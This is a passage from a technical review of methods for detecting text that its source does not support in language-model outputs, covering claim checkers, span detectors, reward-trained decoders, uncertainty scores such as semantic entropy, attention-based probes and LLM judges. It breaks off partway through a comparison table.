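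Checkers with similar averages can also score very differently on individual datasets. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared TypeSafe's decision model Jev with Astra, a frontier language model, on 495 of the claims. Their averages differed by 0.6 points, but Jev scored 60.5 to Astra's 46.1 on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, and 48.7 to Astra's 68.8 on AggreFact-CNN. Both gaps are imprecise because each dataset had only about 45 claims, but they are too large to ignore when choosing a checker for one kind of text.

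### One score for a whole summary

Claim checkers work less well when the claim is an entire summary. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) is a small classifier that the company Vectara released in 2023 and uses for a public ranking of summarisers. It takes a source and an output and returns a consistency score between 0 and 1. Users commonly treat an output that scores below 0.5 as unsupported. The model needs under 600 megabytes of memory and processes 2,000 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor.

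Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, ran HHEM on HaluEval. It caught 67.2% of the wrong short answers but only 32.2% of the faulty summaries. They attribute the difference to HHEM giving each summary a single score, which stays high because most sentences in a faulty summary are correct. So they cut each summary into segments, retrieved the matching part of the source for each, and flagged the summary if any segment scored low. This method caught 54.4% of the faulty summaries.

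False positives rose as well, from 20.6% to 31.0%. Any rule that flags a text for its worst part will add some false positives. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported segments and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 34% (1 − 0.95⁸) of fully supported eight-segment summaries. Overall accuracy still improved from 55.8% to 61.7%. On the short answers, the same procedure lowered recall to 54.1%, so the benefit seems to depend on having a long output to divide.

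Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern in naturally occurring errors. On AggreFact-CNN, their system caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, given the whole summary at once, caught 21. The system was right on 15 summaries that this model got wrong, eight of them because the system checked one sentence at a time.

Splitting sentences further into single facts helps much less. When Tang and colleagues split claims this way and checked each fact separately, GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, while MiniCheck-FT5's fell by 1.4, and the checking took two to four times as much computation. It therefore makes sense to divide a long output into sentences and keep as much of the source together as the model's input limit allows.

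### Marking the unsupported words

A span detector scores every token using the full text as context, so you don't have to decide how to divide the output. LettuceDetect, the standard small example, is a ModernBERT model that Kovács and Recski trained on RAGTruth's human annotations.

The input is one long sequence: a start marker, the source, a separator, the question, another separator, and the answer. They capped it at 4,096 tokens. ModernBERT returns a vector for each token, and an added layer turns each vector into a probability p that the token is unsupported. The training labels y are 1 for answer tokens inside a span that the annotators marked and 0 for other answer tokens. Source and question tokens have a special label that excludes them from the loss, so they inform the prediction without being predicted themselves. Over the set A of answer tokens, the loss is the usual cross-entropy:

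L = −(1/|A|) Σₜ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

If "100" scored 0.8 and "passengers" 0.7 in the ferry sentence, and every other word scored below the threshold of 0.5, the trained detector would mark "100 passengers" as one span. A reader could then see which words may be unsupported, which a low score for the whole sentence would not show.

The large version has 396 million parameters and handles at least 30 responses a second on one graphics processor. It reached an F1 of 79.2 on RAGTruth's test set, where a response counts as flagged if any of its tokens is marked. Luna, an earlier encoder trained on labels by GPT-4, had reached 65.4, and a Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters, trained on the same corpus as the large version, had reached 78.7. Only RAG-HAT, a detector based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, did better, with 83.9. The large version's F1 ranged from 88.5 on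 business descriptions to 59.7 on news summaries. Part of this gap arises because errors are far more common in the descriptions, which raises F1 for any detector.

Finding the exact unsupported words is harder. Span F1 compares the characters the detector marks with those the annotators marked. LettuceDetect scored 58.9 and the Llama-2 model scored 52.7. On summaries, LettuceDetect marked only 35% of the characters the annotators had marked.

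### Adapting a small decoder

Encoders return scores without reasons. A decoder, the type of model behind chatbots, writes text, so it can set out its reasoning before a verdict. Training all of a decoder's weights takes a lot of memory, and most people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million weights, while A and B at rank 64 have 128,000 together. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. The constant α scales the correction.

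*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) applied this to Gemma 3, a one-billion-parameter decoder, with a rank of 64 and the frozen weights compressed to four bits each. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short rationale and a verdict for each of the 30,400 claims in LLM-AggreFact's development set. The researchers kept the 24,100 cases where the verdict matched the human label, and trained the small model to write the rationale and then the verdict. It scored 78.1 on the test set. The same model trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5, barely above the 55.7 Gemma scored without any training.

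Rao and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential for a model of this size. That seems too strong, because MiniCheck-FT5 is smaller, writes no reasoning and had already scored 74.7. Their verdict-only model also scored 21.7 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims on which guessing gives 50. A score that low looks more like a fault in the training or the answer format than a lack of reasoning. The 78.1 also needs qualifying, because the training claims came from the same datasets as the test claims, whereas MiniCheck's did not.

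### Training by reward

A decoder can also mark spans by writing out a list of the unsupported passages. Supervised training teaches it to reproduce the annotators' lists, but RAGTruth contains no example reasoning for it to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the decoder writes its own reasoning and list, a program scores the list against the annotations, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

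Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, first tested whether models already had some ability to find unsupported spans by reasoning, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. They ran two models that had not been trained for this task several times on each input and kept the best attempt. On a single attempt, reasoning helped one model slightly and the other not at all, but its advantage grew with the number of attempts. The models could evidently find the right spans by reasoning, but not reliably.

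Their reward is span F1, with a reward of 1 for an empty list when the response has no errors. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same input and gives each an advantage, (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. This combination pushed the model towards finding nothing, and a small invented case shows why. Suppose it makes four attempts at a clean response and four at a faulty one:

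| Response | Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | empty list, twice | 1 | +1.00 each |
| Clean | some span, twice | 0 | −1.00 each |
| Faulty | empty list | 0 | −0.93 |
| Faulty | span far off | 0.1 | −0.56 |
| Faulty | span slightly better | 0.2 | −0.19 |
| Faulty | span nearly right | 0.7 | +1.67 |

In the invented case, an empty list gets an average advantage of +0.36 and a marked span −0.21. The model can easily get a perfect score on a clean response by returning nothing, while most attempts to locate an error are imprecise, so training makes them less likely. During training, precision stayed high and recall fell. Scaling down the reward for correct empty lists wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scaling. Su and colleagues instead halved the advantages for clean responses, which brings the averages in the invented case to +0.02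 and −0.01. Averaged over RAGTruth's three tasks, their 7-billion-parameter model scored a span F1 of 50.1 with supervised training, 54.2 with plain GRPO and 55.9 with the correction.

Some inputs are so hard that every attempt in a group fails, and then there is no difference to learn from. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, address this with a teacher. When an attempt scores below 0.6, a larger model may comment on the reasoning and ask a guiding question without revealing the answer, and the smaller model tries again. Each extra round reduces the reward, so the model has an incentive to succeed alone, and in testing it gets no help. Hints that leaked the answer produced a worse detector, with a span F1 of 61.7 instead of 63.3. These are the overall results on RAGTruth:

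| Detector | Parameters | Span F1 | Response F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.4 billion | 58.9 | 79.2 |
| Su and colleagues' largest | 14 billion | 58.3 | not reported |
| Qwen3, supervised training | 4 billion | 58.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3, plain GRPO | 4 billion | 60.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3, SOPO | 4 billion | 63.3 | 84.8 |

SOPO still beat plain GRPO when Dong and colleagues ran both detectors ten times, although they trained each only once. SOPO was better at marking where the errors are, but supervised training was already as good at deciding whether a response contains any error. LettuceDetect does very well for a model a tenth of the size that writes no reasoning. It scores slightly higher than SOPO on question answering (64.4 to 63.9) and loses mainly on summaries (44.6 to 55.7).

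Training with rewards doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. When Rao and colleagues trained their one-billion-parameter checker further with GRPO, its score fell from 78.1 to 74.2, and it increasingly accepted claims that reused the document's phrases, relying on resemblance as a shortcut. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues found that when span detectors reason, their wrong predictions are associated with reasoning that doesn't refer to evidence in the source.

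### The cost of labels

An objection to this view is that trained checkers need labelled errors, which take a lot of work to produce. At least two people compared every response in RAGTruth with its source. A new language or kind of document may require the same work again.

The objection is now much weaker for claim checkers. MiniCheck's 14,000 synthetic training examples needed no human annotators, and the method has also worked for a larger model. A later 7-billion-parameter version, trained on synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B, led the LLM-AggreFact benchmark ahead of much larger models, according to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Rao and colleagues report its score as 77.4.

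Careful selection of training examples can matter more than their number. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, started with 52,000 public examples, some of them made with MiniCheck's procedures. They kept one part for reinforcement learning and used the other for supervised training. A large model first added reasoning and an explanation to each example in the supervised part. They then discarded an example from that part if the large model's verdict contradicted the existing label, if the explanation didn't make the model being trained more likely to give the correct label, or if the example didn't help with a varied set of other cases. The filtering reduced the total to 28,000 examples. After both stages of training, an 8-billion-parameter checker reached a macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two verdicts) of 86.4, compared with 81.2 without the filtering. These figures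 come from a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact plus one other dataset, so they aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

A checker trained on synthetic labels from GPT-4 will also learn GPT-4's mistakes. Filtering against human labels limits this, but only where such labels exist. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with about 21% of the human labels in LLM-AggreFact's development set, and Rao and colleagues dropped those cases without finding out which label was right. Some of them were probably the difficult claims that a checker most needs in its training data.

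Span detectors still depend more on human labels. LettuceDetect, Su and colleagues' models and SOPO all learned from RAGTruth's hand-marked spans. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) partly reduces this dependence by training a detector together with a generator that improves alongside it. It reports that training on question answering alone raised F1 on business descriptions from 72.2 to 81.4. But flagging every description would already give a response-level F1 of about 80, so this is weak evidence that a detector can do without labels for each new kind of text.

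## The view that the generator's uncertainty gives unsupported text away

Researchers who study the generator instead of the source reason that a model is guessing when it makes something up, and that guessing has measurable effects. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many mentions of the name gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", no profession stands out, so the model spreads the probability over many. It still has to write one of them, and will probably write the wrong one.

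How a generator's uncertainty can be measured depends on the level of access to the model. Anyone who can query the generator can ask the same question again and compare the answers. Using its probabilities requires an interface that returns them, and using its internal states requires access to the model itself. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, calls these methods black-box, grey-box and white-box, respectively.

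Most of these methods never compare the output with the source, although the generator may have had the source in its input. They infer that the source does not support a statement if the generator was unsure when producing it. Here, "sure" means only that the model gives one continuation a high probability or gives the same answer every time.

### Word probabilities

Before it writes a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the J tokens of a sentence had probabilities p₁ … p_J, the two simplest risk scores are

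- average = −(1/J) Σⱼ log pⱼ
- maximum = maxⱼ (−log pⱼ)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 4 means that it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. With invented probabilities and each word as one token, two of the ferry sentences might score like this:

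| Output | Probabilities | Perplexity | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone aboard the ferry became sick." (supported) | 0.6 for every word | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| "All 100 passengers on board fell ill." (contradicted) | 0.1 for "passengers", 0.9 for the rest | 1.52 | 2.30 |

Perplexity ranks the supported sentence as riskier because the model could have phrased it in many ways, so no single word was very likely. The maximum ranks the two sentences correctly because it uses only the most surprising word, but it would fail just as easily on a supported sentence with one unusual word.

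Entropy describes the whole distribution at a position instead of the word the model ended up writing:

H = −Σ_w p(w) log p(w)

The sum runs over the vocabulary. If "people" had a probability of 0.9 and "passengers" 0.1, the entropy before the choice was only 0.33, because one word had most of the probability. The word the model wrote, "passengers", was still surprising, with a −log p of 2.30. A detector usually takes the mean or the maximum of the entropies over a sentence.

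Manakul and colleagues tested these scores on the GPT-3 biographies that Sinha later used. They gave GPT-3 only a person's name, and annotators judged about 73% of the 1,908 sentences it wrote to be at least partly wrong. They measured each score by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A random score would get 0.73, the share of sentences with errors. Scoring by the average reached 0.83 and scoring by the maximum reached 0.88, so GPT-3's probabilities carried information about its errors.

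If the generator's probabilities are unavailable, another model, called a scorer, can process the finished text and supply its own. This worked badly in this test. With LLaMA-30B as the scorer, the average reached only 0.75, and some other scorers did no better than chance. Manakul and colleagues suggest that models phrase things differently, so a scorer can give ordinary words a low probability just because it would have worded the sentence another way. The scorer's mean entropy did better, at 0.81.

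### Asking again

SelfCheckGPT needs no probabilities. If a model has learned a fact, it should state that fact each time, whereas its inventions should vary from one attempt to the next. The method works like this:

1. The generator writes the response to be checked, choosing the likeliest words.
2. It answers the same prompt N more times with some randomness in the choice of words. Manakul and colleagues used 20 samples.
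3. A comparison method scores each sentence of the response against each sample.
4. The mean over the samples is the sentence's risk score.

For the third step they borrowed methods that other researchers use to compare an output with its source, and put the samples where the source would be. With rᵢ as the sentence, Sₙ as the nth sample and sₙₖ as that sample's kth sentence, two of the versions are

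- BERTScore version = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ maxₖ BERTScore(rᵢ, sₙₖ)
- NLI version = (1/N) Σₙ P(contradiction | Sₙ, rᵢ)

The NLI version discards the neutral label and rescales the probabilities of the other two to sum to 1. In another version, ChatGPT judges whether the sample supports the sentence, answering yes or no.

| Score | AUC-PR for wrong sentences |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 |
| Samples, BERTScore | 0.82 |
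| GPT-3's probabilities, average | 0.83 |
| GPT-3's probabilities, maximum | 0.88 |
| Samples, NLI | 0.93 |
| Samples, ChatGPT | 0.93 |

Sampling beat probabilities only when the method for comparing the samples was good. The BERTScore version used the same 20 samples as the other versions but did no better than the average log-probability, which requires no extra computation.

Manakul and colleagues also kept their comparison methods but replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. When ChatGPT did the comparing, the score for finding wrong sentences hardly changed. But the score on a harder task, finding the badly wrong sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not invented outright, rose from 0.53 to 0.65, where chance is 0.30. The correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. A capable comparison method therefore does better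 with a real reference text than with the generator's other attempts. SelfCheckGPT makes most sense when no such text exists, which is the case it was meant for.

### Semantic entropy

A model's repeated answers to a question can differ in wording but not in meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, accounts for this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers belong to the same group, or cluster, if each entails the other. The check includes the question because "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" in answer to "What is the capital of France?"

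Suppose someone gives a model the ferry item and asks five times how many passengers fell ill. The answers are "95", "Ninety-five passengers fell ill", "All 95 of them", "100" and "All 100 passengers". An NLI model or a general language model compares them and finds two meanings, with three answers in one cluster and two in the other. The simplest version of the method takes each cluster's share of the answers as its probability:

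SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c) = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.306 + 0.367 ≈ 0.67 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm. The entropy would be 0 if all five answers had meant 95, and ln 5, or 1.61, if each had meant something different. Comparing the strings rather than their meanings would give 1.61 here, because no two answers are identical. The full version weights each answer by the probability the generator gave it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that plain counting works about as well.

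In this example, semantic entropy gives a useful warning but doesn't show which answer is wrong. The score is calculated for each question, not each answer, so "95" and "100" get the same risk score, although the source supports one and contradicts the other. A similarity measure or a trained checker at least scores the two answers separately.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and school arithmetic. Six models each produced ten sample answers per question. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without the grouping reached 0.691. Another baseline, in which the model is given its own sampled answers and rates whether its main answer is true, reached 0.698.

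### Tests without a source

Some of those questions came from reading-comprehension datasets, where each question has a passage that contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. But it means their 0.790 describes models answering from memory. When a model has the passage, most of its guesses disappear, and the errors that remain may have other causes, such as misreading.

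Later work has continued to withhold the passages. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the entailment checks with distances between embeddings and reached an average AUROC of 0.793, again over 30 combinations of models and question sets. It also withheld the passages for every set except the arithmetic problems. In SelfCheckGPT's main experiment, GPT-3 was given only a name to write from.

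The missing source also changes what counts as an error. All these studies count an answer as wrong if it is false, so they trained or tested their detectors on factuality instead of faithfulness to a source. Some evidence suggests that the results do not carry over to faithfulness. *OpenHalDet* includes answers that four newer models wrote from RAGTruth's inputs, and semantic entropy's AUROC on those answers ranged from 0.51 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

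### Meta-models

A single score uses one symptom of uncertainty. A meta-model combines several. It is a small classifier that predicts, from measurements of another model, whether that model's output is wrong. Building one takes four steps:

1. The generator writes a large number of outputs. For each word or claim, a program records a list of numbers called features, such as its log-probability and entropy.
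2. People, or a stronger model, label each word or claim as an error or not.
3. The classifier learns to predict the label from the features.
4. When the generator writes something new, the program computes the same features and the classifier turns them into a risk score.

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier. It turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

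Here x is the list of features, w the weights and b a constant. The model can't learn that a feature matters only in combination with another. Gradient boosting can learn such combinations because it adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A small transformer can also use the order of the words and the features of neighbouring words.

In *MetaToken*, Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) give a clear example of the idea, which they call meta-classification. Four models described photographs, which served as the source, and the task was to find objects in the description that the photograph doesn't show. Each object had 42 features, including its log-probability, the entropy at its first token, its position in the description, the number of times the description names it, and the attention to the picture in each of 32 attention heads (components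 that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one). A program labelled the objects by comparing them with a list of what is in the photograph.

For descriptions by the model LLaVa, log-probability alone gave an AUROC of 0.71. With all the features, logistic regression reached 0.90 and gradient boosting 0.91, but gradient boosting took 54 seconds to train instead of half a second. Four features usually gave most of the benefit.

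In a ranking of the features, the most useful was the number of times the description names the object, followed by the attention to the picture. Log-probability ranked below both, and entropy was seventh of 11. A count of mentions does not measure uncertainty. A meta-model uses whatever separates errors from correct output in its training data, so its success is only weak evidence that errors are guesses.

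Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, used a logistic regression with two features, semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty. Verbal uncertainty is how doubtful an answer sounds, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth". To measure it, they had a larger language model rate several sampled answers to each question and averaged the ratings. A model that replies "I don't know" every time has low semantic entropy but high verbal uncertainty, and it hasn't claimed anything false. Many wrong answers show the opposite pattern, in which the model gives different answers on different runs and sounds certain each time.

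The tests covered three models and three sets of questions, all answered from memory. The combination had a higher AUROC than either feature alone in eight of the nine cases, but the gain over the better feature was never more than 4.5 points. For Llama 3.1, the combination's AUROC was 0.80 on trivia questions, against 0.79 for the better feature, and 0.76 against 0.71 on questions about less familiar subjects.

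Ji and colleagues also trained linear models to predict both features from Llama's internal state at the last token of the question, before it had written any answer. The AUROC fell only from 0.76 to 0.75 on the less familiar subjects, but from 0.66 to 0.57 on a set of real search queries. A score computed before the answer can flag a risky question, but it can't show which sentence is unsupported, and the reader of a long summary usually needs to know that.

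### Probes on hidden states

Each layer of a transformer computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token, and the last layer's vector determines the probabilities of the next token. Hidden states contain far more information than those probabilities, so researchers have trained meta-models, called probes, directly on them.

SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, is the best-known early probe. It passes a statement through a language model, takes the hidden states from one layer, and feeds them to a small neural network trained to separate true statements from false. In a 32-layer model, Azaria and Mitchell found layers near the 28th the most useful. SAPLMA also works on text the model didn't write, provided the person running it has a suitable model and labelled examples.

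The richness of hidden states is also a drawback, because they encode the topic, the style and much else, and a probe can easily learn that certain topics in its training data tend to go with errors. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) saw this in training in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*. Their classifiers began to overfit (memorise the training examples instead of learning a general pattern) after one to three passes through the data when they used hidden states. Some classifiers that used attention weights instead showed no overfitting after ten passes.

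### Lookback Lens

To compute a token's hidden state, each attention head adds a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, with weights that sum to 1. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) suspected that a model is more likely to write something unsupported when its heads put their weight on the text it has just written instead of on the source. Their idea is one of the few in this family designed for outputs with a source.

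For one head, let A(source) be the average weight on the N tokens of the input, and A(new) the average weight on the tokens written so far. The lookback ratio is

LR = A(source) / (A(source) + A(new))

Because these are averages, the ratio depends on the lengths of the texts. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on the source and the rest on ten new tokens. With a source of 100 tokens, the averages are 0.008 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.29. With a source of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is 0.04, although the head still puts 80% of its weight on the source. A ratio therefore has no fixed meaning, and a classifier has to learn what is normal for each head.

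Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so every token gets 1,024 ratios. Lookback Lens averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and passes the averages to a logistic regression. To train the regression, Chuang and colleagues had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from given documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and people who checked 70 of the summaries agreed with it on 97%.

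When the detector only had to distinguish the passages GPT-4o had marked as unsupported from supported ones, its AUROC was 0.91 on the answers and 0.89 on the summaries. In practice nobody knows in advance where an error begins and ends, so Chuang and colleagues also cut the text into chunks of eight tokens and counted a chunk as unsupported if any part of it was. The scores fell to 0.87 and 0.85. A probe on hidden states did better on these chunks, at 0.97 and 0.95, but both detectors lost most of their advantage over chance when trained on one task and tested on the other.

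Like similarity, the lookback ratio detects additions better than contradictions, because a model can direct all its attention to the source and still combine the source's words wrongly. Researchers still work with these features, and *LEMON* describes them again in October 2026.

### Uncertainty heads

Shelmanov and colleagues argue that Lookback Lens throws away too much by averaging attention weights and then using a linear classifier. Their uncertainty heads are small transformers attached to a language model that stays unchanged. (They have nothing to do with attention heads except that they use their weights as input.) For each token, the features are

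- the weight that every attention head puts on each of the few tokens just before it, usually two to five;
- the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens at that position.

A first network compresses these numbers into a shorter vector. The head then marks each token as inside or outside the claim being scored, so it can score one claim while still using the rest of the text. A transformer encoder processes the sequence, the head averages the encoder's outputs over the claim's tokens, and a two-layer classifier converts the average into a risk score. The whole head has about ten million parameters and adds 5% to the running time.

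The training data came from the generator's answers to 3,300 requests for short biographies of fairly famous people. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and, after writing out its reasoning, labelled each one as supported, unsupported or unknown. Labelling one generator's biographies cost about $100. There was no source document, so "supported" here means that GPT-4o rated the claim as true, whereas for a summary it means that the source text backs the claim.

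These are some of the AUC-PR scores for claims by Mistral 7B. All the trained methods used only biographies as training data. Random guessing would score the same as the share of bad claims.

| Topic | Random | Perplexity | SAPLMA | Lookback Lens | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
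| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Training clearly helps, since perplexity is close to chance on several topics. The uncertainty head is the best of these methods on every topic except landmarks, but the scores are still modest. A score of 0.47 on films means that, averaged over all levels of recall, fewer than half of the flags would be correct.

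Shelmanov and colleagues also kept the transformer and changed only its inputs. On biographies held out for tuning, hidden states alone scored 0.58, lookback ratios 0.61, and the chosen mix of nearby attention and probabilities 0.64. That mix covers only the last few tokens, so in a long answer it does not directly measure attention to a source. It may reflect how smoothly each word follows from the one before. That could be a good sign of factual errors in a biography written from memory, but the experiment does not show that it would reveal departures from a document.

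### RAUQ

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, use a similar signal without any labels or training. They noticed that a few attention heads in each layer put a high weight on the previous token, and that this weight tends to drop when the model writes something false. When they asked Llama 3.1 what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, its answer included a falcon, but he is holding gloves and a dagger. In one head of the 29th layer, the weight fell sharply at the word "falcon".

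Their method, RAUQ, first picks one head per layer, the one with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then computes a confidence c for each token in turn. The first token's confidence is its probability. After that,

cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁

where pᵢ is the token's probability, aᵢ is the chosen head's weight on the preceding token, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. The term cᵢ₋₁ carries doubt forward, because a model that has just written a doubtful word may continue from it with high probability. The layer's risk score is the mean of −log cᵢ over the output, and the final score is the highest among the middle third of the layers.

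Suppose α is 0.2, the previous token's confidence was 0.8 and the current token has a probability of 0.9. With an attention weight of 0.7, the new confidence is 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.63. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence drops to 0.24, although the token's probability is still 0.9. RAUQ could therefore flag a false word that perplexity would miss.

That value of α is for base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. For instruction-tuned models, the kind behind chatbots, Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.9 and replace the probability with an entropy-based measure. The attention term then has a weight of only 0.1, so RAUQ is largely an entropy score on the models most people use.

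RAUQ's clearest advantage is speed. It added 0.3% to the time Llama 3.1 needed for an output, while semantic entropy added 450% because the model had to write several more answers. On summaries, where the generator does have a source, RAUQ beat perplexity by a small margin with one base model and lost to it with another. AlignScore, the trained checker, graded those summaries, so a high result means RAUQ tends to agree with AlignScore.

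### Sure but unsupported

Uncertainty cannot reveal all unsupported text, because models regularly write such text without being unsure. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, had Llama 3 answer questions from a reading-comprehension dataset ten times each. For about 12% of its wrong answers, all ten attempts were identical. Semantic entropy is then exactly 0, the same as for a correct answer that never varies, so no threshold can separate the two. The method can therefore catch at most about 88% of the errors on this dataset unless it flags every answer.

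To fix this, they trained the generator on several differently worded versions of each correct answer, which made its outputs more varied in general. Correct answers then varied mostly in wording, while wrong ones more often varied in meaning. Semantic entropy's AUROC on the dataset rose from 0.705 to between 0.749 and 0.759. Ordinary fine-tuning had already raised it to 0.720, so the varied wording accounts for only part of the gain. The method also requires retraining the generator, which few people who check summaries can do.

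Other proponents of the view accept this limit. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions it learned from its training data. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that most of the false answers to which RAUQ gave its lowest risk scores were common misconceptions.

The problem is larger when statements are checked against the source instead of the truth. "The ferry had left Oslo, the capital of Norway" adds a fact that any current model has learned in training. Its words would have high probabilities and repeated attempts would agree on it, so every score that measures only uncertainty would rate it as safe. Word probabilities alone don't show whether the model relied on the source or on its training, so researchers remove the source and measure how the probabilities change.

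A model can misread a source just as consistently. If the ferry item's second sentence leads a model to apply the figure of 100 to the passengers, it may well do so on every attempt, since every attempt starts from the same text.

### Unsure only about wording

The inference also fails in the other direction, when a model is unsure how to word something that the source supports. Perplexity made this error with "Everyone aboard the ferry became sick", and semantic entropy was designed to prevent it. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model's answers were worded differently but all placed refineries and power plants in the industrial sector of construction. Plain entropy flagged the answer, but semantic entropy did not, because it put all the versions into one cluster.

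Clustering can separate answers that agree but differ in detail. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the two answers fell into separate clusters and semantic entropy wrongly signalled an error.

Longer outputs add uncertainty about which facts to include. One faithful summary of the ferry item might give the port and the day, while another might give the number of people who fell ill. Neither entails the other, so semantic entropy would treat them as disagreeing. SelfCheckGPT's BERTScore version would also penalise each for facts the other leaves out. Its NLI version handles this better in principle, because a fact missing from a sample is labelled neutral and the formula ignores neutral labels.

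Farquhar and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with biographies, where a regenerated sentence might describe a person's family instead of their profession. They solved it by splitting each biography into claims and having a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The generator then answered every question three more times, and they averaged the semantic entropy over a claim's questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method beat asking the model whether each claim was true. But it requires several new answers for every claim, whereas a trained checker like MiniCheck needs only the claim and the source.

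## The view that a general language model should read and judge

Deciding whether a source supports a statement takes reading comprehension. To reject "All 100 passengers on board fell ill", a checker has to combine facts from both sentences of the ferry item. General language models already do this kind of reading in ordinary use. Supporters of LLM judges therefore see little need for a special detector, and regard a trained checker as at most a substitute that costs less to run.

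A judge also needs no labelled errors and no access to the generator. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* that many existing detectors are hard to train and maintain because they chain several components, whereas a judge needs only a prompt.

### What to ask the judge

The simplest judge receives the source, the whole output and an instruction to rely only on the source, and it returns one verdict. Many prompts also include an instruction to write out the reasoning first, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Another kind of judge receives a list of single claims and returns a verdict on each.

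A bare yes or no cannot rank outputs from safe to risky. If the model's interface returns probabilities, one can calculate a score from the token where the answer begins:

support = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

With p(yes) = 0.60 and p(no) = 0.20, the score is 0.75, and the remaining probability belongs to other words the model might have written. This works less well when the model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes "yes" or "no". An alternative is to ask the model several times and average its verdicts. ChainPoll, a tool from the company Galileo, does this with GPT-4o, according to *Models Ranked for Hallucinations*.

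A judge can also mark the unsupported words or describe each error in a sentence. This is harder than giving a verdict but more useful to someone who has to correct the text.

Splitting a text into claims helps some checkers and hurts others. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared the two approaches on four collections of summaries with human labels. These are some of the average balanced accuracies, with the better of two prompts wherever a general model judged whole summaries:

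| Checker | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large | 65.2 | 58.3 |
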